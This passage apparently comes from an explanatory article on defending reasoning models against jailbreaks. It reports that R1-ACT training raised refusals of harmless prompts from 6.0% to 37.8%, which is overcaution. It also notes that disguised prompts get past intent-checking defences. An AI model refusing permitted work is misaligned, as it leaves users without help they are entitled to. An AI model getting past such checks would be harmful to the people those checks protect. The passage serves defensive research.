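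If models don't use their reasoning to judge a request, developers could train them to. Ri and colleagues tested six methods for this, including R1-ACT, which trains models on reasoning that explicitly assesses whether a request is harmful. On Qwen3 8B, R1-ACT cut the attack success rate from 86.9% to 57.0%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 6.0% to 37.8%. On the other three models, it raised both rates. The other methods also mostly lowered one rate while raising the other. A model can learn to write a safety check without becoming better at judging which requests are harmful.

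Another approach is to train the model to treat a disguised request as it would the plain one. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) does this with about 100 pairs of plain and disguised requests. On most of the five reasoning models tested, the training stopped nearly all attacks, including those that adapted to the model, and roughly preserved the models' usefulness. This is promising because it doesn't rely on longer reasoning to uncover the request's aim.

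Developers can also add a separate system that checks the reasoning. *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) examines whether a model's reasoning stays consistent with its authorized task. It cut the success rate of attacks designed for reasoning models, which was often close to 100%, to 15% or lower on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Two existing defences that analyse a prompt's intent let through 80% and 94% of attempts in one of those attacks, so checking intent can fail when a prompt is disguised to mislead the check.

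The largest recent improvement comes from a new model with new safety training. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. It also says Astra is more robust over longer stretches of work. The rise in refusals is about 2.0 in log-odds, whereas moving GPT-5.6 Terra from low to high effort shifted its single-attempt rate by only about 0.12. The comparison is rough, because the two tests cover different attacks and Astra is more capable than Sol in other ways. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a model's training currently matters more than how long it reasons.
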